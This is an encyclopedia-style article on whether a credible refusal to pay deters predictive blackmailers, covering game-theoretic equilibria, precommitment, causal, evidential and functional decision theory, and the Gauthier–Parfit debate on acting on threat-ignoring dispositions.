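# Does a credible refusal to be blackmailed deter adversaries who can predict it?

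## Blackmail as a game, and the argument that refusing prevents it

In game theory and decision theory, blackmail is a threat to do harm that the threatener would not otherwise choose to do, made to obtain a payment or an act. This includes threats that don't involve secrets, such as a gang's threat to burn down a shop unless the owner pays. People are commonly advised never to pay, partly because a blackmailer who can foresee a refusal has nothing to gain from making the threat, so a person who would refuse should seldom face one. Economists have studied such threats since the 1950s, and philosophers of rational choice have since studied them from the victim's point of view.

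A small example contains most of the problem. A newly elected mayor has secrets, and a crime boss knows them. She can threaten to publish them or leave him alone. If she threatens, he can pay or refuse, and if he refuses she publishes. Suppose the results, in units of whatever each of them cares about, are these:

| What happens | Mayor (victim) | Crime boss (blackmailer) |
|---|---|---|
| She makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
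| She threatens, he pays | −10 | +20 |
| She threatens, he refuses | −100 | −1 |

Four letters stand for the gains and losses in the table. The mayor loses *d* (10) if he pays and *D* (100) if the boss carries out her threat. The boss gains *g* (20) if he pays and loses *c* (1) if he refuses. All four are above zero and *D* is larger than *d*, and this order matters more than the exact numbers. It also makes this blackmail rather than a hard bargain because, in the terms of *Extortion and trade negotiations*, a victim who resists ends up worse off than if the extorter had never approached him.

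### Two stable outcomes

A policy is a rule that specifies what an agent does in each situation it might face, including situations that never arise. The mayor can choose between two simple policies, to pay if threatened or to refuse.

Suppose the mayor would pay if threatened. The boss then does best by threatening, which gains her 20, while leaving him alone gains her nothing. Given her threat, he does best by paying, because he loses 10 instead of 100. Neither could gain by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Now suppose the mayor would refuse. The boss would lose 1 by threatening, so she doesn't threaten. The mayor has no reason to change either, because he loses nothing by planning to refuse a threat that never comes. This is also a Nash equilibrium, and the mayor much prefers it to the first.

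Most game theorists would still reject this equilibrium. They usually require subgame perfection, which means that each player's planned move must be in that player's interest at every point of the game, including points that are never reached. Once the threat arrives, the mayor loses 10 if he pays and 100 if he refuses, so refusing is not in his interest. His plan to refuse therefore fails the test, and the only equilibrium left is the one in which the boss threatens and the mayor pays. On this analysis his refusal is a bluff, and a boss who thinks through the mayor's options will threaten him anyway.

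This structure is familiar in economics. In *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, Rasmusen (2005) describes a monopolist who earns 300 if a rival stays out of the market. If the rival enters, the monopolist can share the market and earn 50, or start a price war and earn 0. He would like the rival to expect a price war, but sharing earns him more once the rival has entered, so the rival ignores the warning and enters. The "stay out" equilibrium is also fragile in another way, which applies to the mayor too. The mayor is indifferent between a policy of refusing and a policy of paying only if he is certain that no threat will come. If there is even a 1% chance that the boss threatens him by mistake, the policy of refusing leaves him 0.9 worse off on average (1% of the difference between 100 and 10).

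A precommitment would make the mayor's refusal credible. This is a step taken in advance that makes a later choice impossible to change or heavily penalizes changing it. Rasmusen advises modeling such a step as an extra move at the start of the game. If hypnosis could make a resolution unbreakable, the mayor could undergo it on a public livestream before the boss approached him. She would then get −1 from blackmailing him and 0 from leaving him alone, so she would leave him alone. The mayor would get 0 with hypnosis and −10 without it, so he would choose hypnosis, and this longer game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with no blackmail. Subgame perfection therefore only rules out deterrence by a victim who remains free to change his mind.

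Real precommitments are more ordinary than hypnosis. Schelling (1980) wrote in *The Strategy of Conflict* that protection against extortion depends on "refusal, unavailability, or inability, to negotiate", and gave the example of tariff talks. If one side's delegates have authority to discuss only cheese and cars, a threat to raise an unrelated tariff won't work on them. Schelling also stressed that the other party has to know about the commitment. To be deterred, they also have to believe it.

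Credibility is often defined only by what the adversary believes. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure its rivals, defines a credible commitment as one that adversaries believe will be upheld. A slightly stricter definition is useful for blackmail, because a victim can be believed and still pay. A credible refusal is a policy of not paying that the agent would follow and that the blackmailer believes the agent would follow.

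The mayor might try to get the same protection without a hypnotist, just by adopting a policy of refusing. Pruss (2015) considers this on his blog for an agent who weighs only the effects of his acts. Adopting the policy would have been to the mayor's advantage, but he can drop it again, and once the blackmailer has made her demand, he is better off dropping it. This leaves him as exposed as before.

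People abandon such policies less readily than this reasoning implies. In *Credible Threats*, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) ran experiments on a family of games with the mayor's structure. In one version, the first player can settle for $7 and leave the second $13, or she can grab, which would give her $17 and him $3. If she grabs, he can accept his $3 or punish her, which leaves both with nothing. If both players care only about money, the only subgame-perfect outcome is that she grabs and he accepts. But when the second player could send a message beforehand, threats to punish changed what the players expected, made second players punish more often, and discouraged grabbing.

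Dufwenberg and colleagues offer anger as the explanation. In their model, a person's frustration is the gap between what he expected and the best he can still get, and he values hurting the other player in proportion to it. A second player who has issued his warning and expects 13 dollars, but can now get 3 at most, is frustrated by 10. He may then be willing to give up the 3 to wipe out her 17. This takes very little anger, because the parameter that measures it only has to exceed about 0.018. If the mayor's payoffs are read as dollars and put into the same formula, the parameter has to exceed about 0.43, some 24 times as much. Refusing leaves the boss 21 worse off than payment would, a little more than the 17 at stake in the experiment, but the mayor loses 90 by refusing, while the second player lost only 3 by punishing. So anger may well make a refusal credible when the person refusing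 loses little by it, but it is a weaker support when he loses a lot.

### The blackmailer's own bluff

The example so far has assumed that the boss publishes automatically whenever the mayor refuses. In reality she would have to decide whether to publish, and Daniel Ellsberg built his account of coercion around that decision. His *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968) is the text of a lecture he gave on March 10, 1959. In his game, the victim chooses whether to comply or resist, and the threatener chooses whether to accept the result or punish. He argued that threats have a built-in implausibility, because carrying them out usually leaves the threatener worse off.

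With this extra move, the crime boss can respond to the mayor's refusal by publishing, which leaves her worse off by 1, or by letting the matter drop, which loses her nothing. She lets it drop, so her threat is a bluff by the same test that earlier showed the mayor's refusal to be one. The mayor foresees this and refuses, so she gains nothing by approaching him.

*Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) reaches this result in a model where the threatener cannot commit to carrying out her threat. If carrying it out would leave her worse off, she gets no money. Rasmusen finds the same result in nuisance lawsuits, where the plaintiff hopes for a settlement but would spend more on a trial than he could expect to win. The defendant can see that the plaintiff will give up before trial, so he rejects every offer, and the plaintiff never sues. This is true however much a trial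 would cost the defendant. Likewise, a larger *D* does not help the mayor's blackmailer if he would not carry out his threat.

Blackmailers do collect money, though, so some must have a way round the problem. Ellsberg listed four. The threatener can bind herself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that she loses by backing down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational for her, or appear irrational, which is easiest if she really is irrational. Rasmusen's plaintiff uses a version of the first method by paying his lawyer the full trial fee in advance, with no refund. Going to court then costs him nothing more, so he will go if he has any chance of winning, and he can demand the expected award plus everything the defendant would spend on a defence.

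A threat can work even when the person making it would gain nothing by carrying it out. The economist Tim Harford describes a bank robbery from December 1958 in a column reprinted by InvestSMART as *The art of blackmail* (2013). An elderly woman put a glass of colourless liquid on the counter and handed the teller a note saying that it was acid and that she would throw it unless he filled her bag. Throwing it would only have lengthened her sentence, but the teller gave her the money. When the police caught her on a later attempt, the glass held tap water. Harford points out that the money was not the teller's own, and that even a small doubt about the robber's sanity can make such a threat effective.

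The payoffs determine how small a doubt is enough. *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) used the term "critical risk" for the probability at which a decision-maker is indifferent between two courses. Its example was a government deciding whether to launch a nuclear attack before its opponent did. In blackmail, each party has a critical risk. If the mayor thinks the boss will carry out her threat with probability *r*, he expects to lose *rD* by refusing and *d* by paying, so he pays when *r* is above *d*/*D*, which is 10 per cent. If the boss thinks he will pay with probability *p*, she expects to gain *pg* − (1 − *p*)*c* from a threat, so she gains on average when *p* exceeds *c*/(*g* + *c*), which is 1/21, or a little under 5 per cent.

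The boss's threat needs much less credibility than the mayor's refusal. The boss gets her money if the mayor thinks there is more than a one-in-ten chance that she will carry out her threat, but he deters her only if she is more than 95 per cent sure that he will refuse. The teller had almost nothing of his own to lose by complying, so even a near-zero chance that the threat was real was enough to make him comply.

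Part of the imbalance arises because the threat in the table is very cheap to carry out. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example in which Alice can press a button that destroys 10,000 dollars of Bob's money at a cost to herself of 500, and she demands 1,000 dollars not to press it. Bob's critical risk is 10 per cent, the same as the mayor's. But Alice's threat is worth making only if she sees at least a one-in-three chance that he will pay, so Bob needs to do far less than the mayor to convince her that he will refuse. Exposing a secret may also be riskier for the blackmailer than it seems. Harford cites the judge Richard Posner's point that a victim who is not himself a criminal can go to the police, and has nothing left to lose by doing so once his secret is out.

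From here on, unless noted otherwise, the blackmailer is certain to carry out the threat if the victim refuses, and the victim knows this. This is the hard case for a policy of refusing, because anyone could refuse an empty threat.

With that assumption in place, the harm that carrying out the threat would do to the blackmailer no longer protects a victim who would pay. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling calls it a paradox of deterrence that how much a threat would hurt the threatener need not matter much if the other side believes it. *The Blackmail Equation* gives an extreme example, in which a baron threatens to reveal his affair with a countess. Exposure would ruin him too, but as long as he can credibly commit to it, she pays and he is never ruined. Likewise, nobody bears *D* or *c* in either stable outcome of the mayor's game. *D* and *c* matter only because the players foresee them,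 which is why so much depends on what the boss expects the mayor to do.

### The deterrence argument

A predictor is someone who forecasts the agent's policy and acts on that forecast before the agent acts. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, allow that the predictor may use a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. A crime boss who has asked around about the mayor's temper is a predictor, though perhaps not a very accurate one.

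The argument that refusing prevents blackmail has five premises, and each of them can fail.

1. A refused threat costs the blackmailer something. This fails when other targets are watching, as in *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, where an extorter with twenty victims may welcome one refusal because punishing it frightens the other nineteen into paying.
2. The blackmailer forms a forecast of the victim's policy. She may have no way of learning anything about him, or may not take the trouble.
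3. She threatens only if the forecast makes it pay. An indiscriminate blackmailer, who threatens whatever she expects the victim to do, does not meet this condition, and neither does a crime boss who bound herself to make the threat before the mayor could bind himself to refuse.
4. The victim would in fact refuse. He may give way once the threat is in front of him and a loss of 10 looks small beside a loss of 100.
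5. The harm from threats that come anyway is less than what refusing saves. Frequent mistakes by the blackmailer, or a large enough *D*, can reverse the balance.

The boss correctly predicts that the mayor would refuse, so she would lose *c* by threatening him and gain nothing. She therefore makes no threat, and the mayor loses neither *d* nor *D*. But she will sometimes mistake a refuser for a payer and threaten him, and he then loses the full *D*, a loss as large as ten payments on the table's numbers. The false alarm rate is the probability of this mistake, and the fifth premise is meant to limit the resulting losses. Refusing can therefore be the better policy and still be risky.

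Of the argument's premises, philosophers dispute the one about the victim's own conduct, because they disagree about what a rational agent does once threatened. An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the best expected causal effects, given how things already stand. One who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act she would most like to learn she had chosen. One who follows functional decision theory (FDT) chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. Yudkowsky and Soares, who proposed FDT, maintain that its followers resist extortion without having to bind themselves in advance, since they can adopt the best disposition when they need it.

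## What causal, evidential and functional decision theory tell a blackmailed agent to do

Yudkowsky and Soares support that claim with a case they call Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and her victim. She has written a program that would publish it, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, only the victim can stop it, by wiring her $1,000 within 24 hours. She doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she runs the program only if she is quite sure that the victim will pay. She also predicts the victim perfectly. When the program starts, it sends the victim a blackmail letter, and the victim has just received one.

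In the notation of the mayor's example, *d* and *g* are $1,000, while *D* and *c* are $1,000,000. The crime boss could expect to gain from a threat if she saw even a 5 per cent chance of payment, but this blackmailer has so much to lose that she needs to be more than 99.9 per cent sure of payment. She also can't be bluffing, because the program controls publication.

### Three ways of comparing the same two options

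Followers of all three theories imagine what would happen under each option, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, and choose the option with the highest total. They disagree about what else to imagine changing when they imagine a different choice. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, explains that EDT involves large changes to the agent's picture of the world, CDT minimal ones, and FDT something in between.

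If V is the value of the outcome to the victim and E(V) is its expected value, the three formulas look roughly like this once the letter has arrived:

- EDT: E(V | letter, act)
- CDT: E(V | letter, *do*(act))
- FDT: E(V | *do*(my procedure, given the letter, outputs this act))

The terms after the vertical bar are what the agent supposes when calculating expected value. The *do* comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation and means setting one variable directly, recalculating everything that depends on it and leaving the rest unchanged. In the first two formulas the agent holds the letter fixed as a fact, but in the third the letter is only an input to the procedure.

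Yudkowsky and Soares give each theory a faithful follower: Eve for EDT, Carl for CDT and Fiona for FDT. Eve has the letter, so she supposes first that she pays, which means losing $1,000, and then that she refuses, which means losing $1,000,000. Paying would be much the better news, so she pays. (Strictly, if the blackmailer never makes mistakes, there is no chance that Eve has the letter and refuses, so her formula gives refusal no value at all. That leaves paying as the only option she can consider.)

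Carl asks what his act would cause. The program is already running, and he can't change the blackmailer's decision to run it. He can cause a loss of either $1,000 or $1,000,000, so he pays too. The blackmailer can predict that Eve and Carl will reason this way, so she can safely blackmail them. Each loses $1,000, but would have lost nothing if they were someone who predictably refuses.

Fiona compares what happens if her decision procedure outputs "pay" or "refuse" when it receives a letter like this one. If it outputs "pay", the blackmailer will have predicted that and run the program, so Fiona loses $1,000. If it outputs "refuse", the blackmailer will have predicted that and left the program alone, so Fiona loses nothing. Fiona therefore refuses. The blackmailer can follow this reasoning as easily as she followed Carl's, so Fiona never gets a letter.

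Strangely, if Fiona were holding the letter, she would choose by imagining a world in which she isn't holding it. Schwarz objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that for someone already being blackmailed, not being blackmailed "isn't on the table".

*Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), from MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT, notes that FDT usually agrees with CDT, so Fiona and Carl would do the same thing in most situations. The two theories differ when something other than the agent's own act depends on how she decides, as the blackmailer's prediction does.

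### Subjunctive dependence

Fiona's reasoning relies on what Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence, not on a belief that her refusal can affect the past. Two things are subjunctively dependent when they vary together because both depend on the result of the same computation. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two working calculators, each adding 6288 and 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure that the other will show 7336 too, although neither affects the other. The calculators may well share some history, such as a common designer, but two built by different species on opposite sides of the universe would still agree. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) describes such matching results as holding for logical rather than causal reasons.

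In Mechanical Blackmail, the victim and the blackmailer are like the two calculators. The victim's procedure takes the letter and produces an answer, which the blackmailer has already worked out to decide whether to send the letter. If the procedure produced a different answer, the victim's act and the blackmailer's prediction would both be different.

Ordinary causes also count as subjunctive dependence. If a scribe copies down whatever a calculator displays, her notes depend on the calculation. Coincidences don't count. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, painting one green wouldn't change the other. Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* says that subjunctive dependence includes all causal dependence, and evidential dependence includes all subjunctive dependence. Carl therefore considers the fewest connections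 and Eve the most.

The blackmailer doesn't have to simulate the victim for this to work. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes a predictor who looks up the agent's future choice in a reliable appointment book. This is enough because the book would have a different entry if the agent's procedure had a different output. The paper also describes a predictor who goes only by eye color, which happens to be a good guide to what most people choose. An FDT agent ignores that prediction when deciding, because it would be the same however she reasoned. If the blackmailer chose her victims by eye color, Fiona would get the letter whether or not she was the sort of person who pays, so she would pay.

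In a causal graph of the case, Carl's general disposition has arrows to the blackmailer's prediction and to Carl's own act. The prediction determines whether the program runs, and the program and the act together determine his loss. When Carl considers his options, he changes only the act. No arrow runs from the act to the prediction, so the program still runs whichever option he considers.

Fiona's graph replaces Carl's disposition with the output of her decision procedure when it receives a blackmail letter. She makes her change there, so it affects both the prediction and her act. The graph has a separate output for when no letter comes, and the blackmailer's decision determines which output controls what she does. When she receives the letter, she learns which output she is choosing. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) describes a CDT agent as holding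 fixed whatever isn't downstream of her act, and an FDT agent as holding fixed whatever isn't downstream of her decision procedure. The letter comes before Fiona's act but is downstream of her procedure, so she doesn't hold it fixed.

This way of reasoning requires Fiona to suppose something logically impossible. Her procedure is a mathematical function that outputs "refuse" for this input, so asking what would happen if it output "pay" is like asking what would happen if 6288 and 1048 didn't add up to 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions, and no general method for working out which things depend subjunctively on which. They consider the problem technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians often reason sensibly about the consequences of statements that may turn out to be impossible.

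Barnett sees a serious problem in FDT's use of impossible suppositions. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so an FDT agent could "prove" that any option would be wonderful. Barnett proposes a form of CDT in which the agent asks what would follow from being the kind of agent who pays, or the kind who refuses. One of these suppositions is false, but neither is contradictory, and the prediction becomes an ordinary effect of what kind of agent she is. That would be enough to reach FDT's answer in Mechanical Blackmail, which is to refuse to pay, without the impossible suppositions.

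### A blackmailer who makes mistakes

Yudkowsky and Soares also consider an imperfect blackmailer. Suppose her false alarm rate is 0.0009. If Fiona's procedure outputs "pay", she always gets the letter and loses $1,000. If it outputs "refuse", she gets the letter 0.09 per cent of the time and loses $1,000,000 when she does, for an average loss of $900. She therefore refuses, even after she has received the letter and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake.

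The paper then gives an error rate at which Fiona would pay, but the figure it prints, 0.011 per cent, must be a slip. At that rate a refuser loses only $110 on average, so refusing is even more attractive than before. The authors probably meant 0.11 per cent:

| False alarm rate | Refuser's average loss | Payer's loss | Fiona's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $1,000 | Refuse |
| 0.011% | $110 | $1,000 | Refuse |
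| 0.09% | $900 | $1,000 | Refuse |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,000 | Either |
| 0.11% | $1,100 | $1,000 | Pay |

So Fiona would pay a blackmailer who judges refusers correctly 99.89 per cent of the time. An FDT agent isn't committed to refusing all blackmail, and the threshold for refusing is very high here because the damage is a thousand times the demand.

In an earlier version of the case, refusing remains the better policy even if the blackmailer makes mistakes much more often. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an artificial agent that has grown rich by trading on the stock market. A researcher who has the agent's source code, and can predict it perfectly, has written a virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million. Once the researcher releases the virus, the agent has a day to deactivate it by paying $100 million. This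 case, called Counterfactual Blackmail, has the same structure as Mechanical Blackmail. If the damage is exactly $150 million, refusing remains the better policy until the researcher wrongly threatens refusers two-thirds of the time.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that even on receiving a mistaken letter, Fiona wouldn't wish she could follow CDT for a day. She recognizes that a procedure that switches to CDT under blackmail is one that pays, so the blackmailer would target it more often.

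### XOR Blackmail, where refusing prevents nothing

Eve and Carl both pay in Mechanical Blackmail, so that case can't show whether Eve's willingness to treat her own acts as evidence is a problem in itself. Soares and Fallenstein's Evidential Blackmail can. In this case, the trading agent hears a rumor about the chief executive of a company it has invested in. It thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether the scandal is real. The researcher then sends the agent a message, which explains the whole arrangement and asks for $100 million, if exactly one of two things is true: there is a scandal, or the agent will pay on receiving the message.

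Yudkowsky and Soares use a version with smaller sums, called XOR Blackmail after the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. A homeowner has heard that her house may have termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. The letter asks for $1,000. There are four possibilities:

| | House has termites | House has no termites |
|---|---|---|
| Owner would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
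| Owner would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

An owner who would pay is no less likely to have termites than one who would refuse. All she changes is when the letter comes, and she loses an extra $1,000 whenever her house is sound. (A manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus* also charges her the $1,000 when she has termites, although she gets no letter then. This doesn't affect the verdict.)

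Eve pays anyway. Given that the letter has arrived, paying would mean that she has no termites and refusing would mean that she does, so paying is much better news. A predictor who knows this can find EDT agents with houses without termites and collect $1,000 from each. In Evidential Blackmail, an agent that pays loses $100.2 million on average, nearly all of it to the researcher, while one that refuses loses $600,000.

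Carl and Fiona both refuse, but they disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. If they have termites, both will say that paying wouldn't have got rid of them. Carl will say that he would still have received the letter and would have been another $1,000 poorer, which would mean the infallible predictor had made a mistake. Fiona will say that the letter wouldn't have come.

Refusing deters nothing in XOR Blackmail because the predictor makes no threat. It has no power over the termites and does nothing to the house if the owner refuses. Yudkowsky, writing as EY in *termite dilemma*, objects to the name "XOR Blackmail" for this reason. He points out that an owner who refuses gets a letter only when she has termites, so for her it is a free and valuable warning. In Mechanical Blackmail, by contrast, the blackmailer starts the program because of what she expects the victim to do,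 so a different expectation would have prevented the harm.

When an example involves a misleading correlation, defenders of EDT usually reply that an agent who knows her own motives well enough learns nothing more about the world from her choice, so the correlation disappears. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that self-knowledge doesn't help Eve, because the letter itself guarantees the connection between her payment and the state of her house, so she pays even if she knows herself perfectly.

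Barnett considers another possible defense. The predictor is infallible and the letter has arrived, so if the owner refuses, she certainly has termites. The forecast and the termites are both in the past, so why should the owner treat only the forecast as open to influence? Barnett answers that the kind of agent the owner is affects what the predictor expects of her, but not whether she has termites. Readers who think nothing in the past is open to influence will find this unconvincing, but they still have Carl's reason to refuse.

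Isaacs and Levinstein also treat XOR Blackmail as an objection to EDT, although they prefer an example that doesn't need such an exotic predictor. In their example, a captive sees a red light, which is evidence that his captors will torture him. He can pay a dollar to rig the signal so that a red light is weaker evidence of torture. An EDT agent pays the dollar, even though it does nothing to prevent the torture.

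### Tying one's hands in time

Carl would pay the blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail, but he would also pay to make himself unable to. Like the mayor's hypnosis, a commitment that the blackmailer knew about before making her prediction would save him from a certain loss of $1,000, so it is worth buying at any lower price. Eve would buy it too, because before the letter arrives, learning that she was bound to refuse would be good news. Soares and Fallenstein point out that CDT even recommends building agents that refuse such demands, although it recommends paying once an agent faces one.

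Carl could bind himself by making payment more painful. Pruss imagines an agent who can lower the value of any outcome to himself, for instance by building a robot that will zap him if he gives in, but can't raise it again. In Mechanical Blackmail the zap would have to be worse than losing $999,000, the difference between the damage and the demand. Carl would then prefer to refuse even after getting the letter. He could still make himself pay by attaching an even worse punishment to refusing, but then he would be accepting the zap just to avoid something worse. So he has no reason to undo his commitment, and the blackmailer has none to test it.

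A CDT agent that could rewrite its own decision procedure would go further and protect itself against all future cases of this kind. According to Soares and Fallenstein, it would from then on follow whatever plan had the best causal effects as judged at the time of the rewrite. It would refuse a blackmailer who studied it after the rewrite, but it would still pay one whose information about it was older.

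Their Retro Blackmail case exploits this gap. The virus and the demand are the same as in Counterfactual Blackmail, but the researcher already has a copy of the agent's original source code. Before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, the agent can rewrite itself so that it would refuse to pay. The researcher knows this and has to predict from the original code whether the agent will do it.

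A CDT agent turns down the chance to be rewritten. It reasons that it can no longer affect what the researcher's copy of it decides. If the copy chooses to be rewritten, the researcher will expect a refusal and the agent will be safe whatever it does. If the copy declines, the researcher will release the virus, and the agent will be better off if it is still free to pay. So a rewrite can't help the agent and may hurt it. If the agent were certain that the copy would decline, it would pay as much as $49 million to avoid the rewrite, because being bound to refuse would turn a loss of $100 million into one of at least $150 million. The researcher can foresee this and releases the virus.

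The agent could have protected itself by precommitting before any threat arrived, without giving anything up. But a CDT agent sees no benefit in precommitting once the blackmailer has the information she needs. The nearest human equivalent might be a blackmailer who is an old friend of the mayor, moved abroad years ago, and now works out from memory whether he would pay, including whether he is likely to have sworn not to.

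An agent who takes subjunctive dependence into account accepts the rewrite. The copy runs the same code and faces the same question, so it will give the same answer. If both accept, the researcher expects a refusal and does not release the virus, but if both decline, he releases it.

### Choosing a whole policy

Soares and Fallenstein suggest two changes to CDT, and Retro Blackmail shows why they want both. The first is to choose policies instead of single acts. The agent works out the best policy for all the observations it might make, then applies it to the one it has actually made. Decision theorists call such an agent updateless because it follows the policy that looked best before it learned which situation it is in. In Counterfactual Blackmail, the best policy is to refuse if the virus appears, so the agent refuses even once the virus has appeared. Soares and Fallenstein compare this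 to being unable to tell whether one is looking at a real virus or is only part of the blackmailer's prediction.

With this change alone, a CDT agent refuses in Counterfactual Blackmail but pays in Retro Blackmail, because it still assumes it cannot influence the researcher's copy. The second change is to assume, as Fiona does, that every run of the same procedure gives the same output. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, proposed in 2009, combines the two changes.

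Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that chooses whole policies. Their paper uses a simpler version, in which Fiona chooses only how to respond to the observation she has made, because they believe the difference matters only in some problems with several agents. Both versions give the same answer in Mechanical Blackmail, because the victim has nothing to decide unless the letter comes, so choosing a response to the letter amounts to choosing a policy.

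## Whether refusing is still rational once the threat has come

If the blackmailer makes a mistake and sends Fiona a letter anyway, Fiona still refuses, and loses $1,000,000 to avoid paying $1,000. Someone can find this absurd and still wish to have Fiona's character, because blackmailers so rarely write to people like her. That reaction conflates whether it is good to be a refuser, whether it is rational to become one, and whether it is rational to refuse once a threat has arrived. If blackmailers can predict how a victim will respond, there is a strong case for being a refuser, and for becoming one if possible. Philosophers disagree about whether it follows that the victim should refuse after being threatened. David Gauthier and Derek Parfit were already debating this in the 1980s, before FDT was proposed.

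### Your Fatal Threat

Gauthier wanted to show that self-interested people have reason to keep their promises, even when they would gain by breaking them. He thought people could partly discern each other's dispositions, so nobody would make agreements with a person who broke promises whenever it was advantageous. It is therefore in a person's interest to be trustworthy. Gauthier added that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that it is in the person's interest to have, so keeping a promise is rational even when the person would gain by breaking it.

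Parfit, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, objects that the same reasoning applies to threats, where the conclusion is much harder to believe. In his example, Your Fatal Threat, two people live on a desert island and neither can hide anything from the other. One has a bomb and has become a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out his threats. He plans to enslave the other man by threatening him regularly. The other man can stay free only by becoming a threat-ignorer, who never gives in, and he does. The bomber can see this, so the threats ought to stop, but in a momentary lapse he threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut.

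"Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality" describes two people on an island, one of whom has a bomb that would kill them both. The other is known to ignore threats, so the bomber has every reason not to threaten him, since a refusal would kill the bomber too. But suppose the bomber has a lapse and threatens to set off the bomb unless he is given a coconut. Is it still rational for the threat-ignorer to refuse?

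Gauthier at first held that if someone acquired a disposition because he reasonably believed it would make his life go better, it is rational to act on it. Parfit labels this principle (A). The threat-ignorer's belief was reasonable, so by (A) he acts rationally in keeping the coconut and dying, a conclusion Gauthier once accepted. Gauthier later moved to (B), which requires that the man still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made his life go better. Once he faces the fatal threat, he knows that it didn't, so he can rationally hand over the coconut.

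Parfit then changes the story so that the man knows he would have died some time ago, perhaps by obeying a fatal order, if he had not become a threat-ignorer. Becoming one has therefore made his life go better overall, even if he dies today, so (B) again implies that refusing is rational. Parfit sees some appeal in keeping a promise after gaining from one's trustworthiness, but none in dying for a coconut because a habit of ignoring threats was once useful. In case anyone thinks death is no great loss to a man who would otherwise be a slave, Parfit adds a rescue party that has just landed on the beach and will soon free the man if he gives up the coconut.

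Gauthier has to agree that the man should now try to lose his disposition to ignore threats. Parfit argues that if it would be irrational to keep the disposition, Gauthier can't insist that it is still rational to act on it. He offers Gauthier a replacement principle, (C), which says that it is rational to act on a disposition if one has reason to believe that having it is making one's life go better now. (C) doesn't make it rational for the man to ignore the threat, but it also ruins Gauthier's defense of keeping promises. Someone who could break a promise quickly and in secret would be better off without her trustworthiness while she did so, and (C) therefore allows her to break it. (C) also fails to support sticking to a policy of refusing blackmail once the threat has arrived, because by then the policy has become harmful.

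Perhaps the threat-ignorer chose too crude a disposition and should have made an exception for disasters. Gauthier replies, in a passage Parfit quotes, that the man may reasonably have believed that any exception would make the disposition less valuable in advance. A bomber who knew about an exception for disasters could get his way by threatening one.

### A drug that makes threats useless

Parfit's other example, Schelling's Case, doesn't depend on the victim being unlucky, as Your Fatal Threat does. A robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man unlocks his safe. Giving in is dangerous too, because the robber may kill the whole family to avoid being caught. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber can now see that threats are pointless and that the man is in no state to call the police, so the robber will soon leave. Meanwhile, the man beats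 his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them.

Parfit thinks the man is rational to take the drug but acts irrationally under its influence. Gauthier replied that those acts are good for the man, since they convince the robber that he is immune to threats. So Parfit supposes that the robber watched him take the drug and knows what it does. In that case, burning the manuscripts achieves nothing, but on Gauthier's view it is still rational because it comes from a useful disposition. Parfit finds this very hard to believe.

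Gauthier and Parfit also disagreed about nuclear deterrence. David Lewis had argued that it can be rational to intend to retaliate but irrational to retaliate. Gauthier answered that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the actions it requires. Parfit replied that the policy requires only the intention or disposition, and that the acts are "merely the unwelcome side-effects".

He seems right that a blackmailer's forecast of a refusal deters her, not the refusal itself. But a victim whom others can read can't have the disposition to refuse without its side effects. If the victim would give in when a threat came, he doesn't have the disposition, and the blackmailer will see that.

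Parfit thinks the strength of a disposition may excuse someone from some kinds of criticism, but doesn't make acting on it rational. On his view, the threat-ignorer can be irrational for keeping the coconut even if he can't bring himself to hand it over.

### Gauthier changes his mind about threats

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, withdrew his earlier defense of carrying out threats that have failed. He proposed instead that it is rational to honor a commitment if doing so leaves the agent at least as well off as she would have been with no commitment.

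Gauthier applies this to a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. A wealthy scholar who is very good at reading intentions will pay a woman a million dollars at midnight if she intends to drink a toxin the next morning that would make her ill for a day. By morning the money has either arrived or not, so drinking gains her nothing. Gauthier thinks she should drink it anyway, because a million dollars and a day's illness is better than neither, and she couldn't have formed the intention if she had known she would not drink.

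The conclusion is different when a threat fails. Gauthier imagines two farmers who share the upkeep of a lane. One threatens to stop maintaining it if the other stops helping, and the other stops anyway. If the first farmer carries out his threat, he has no usable lane, whereas if he had never made it, he would at least have maintained the lane alone. So it isn't rational for him to carry out the threat. If he knows this in advance, he can't sincerely make the threat either.

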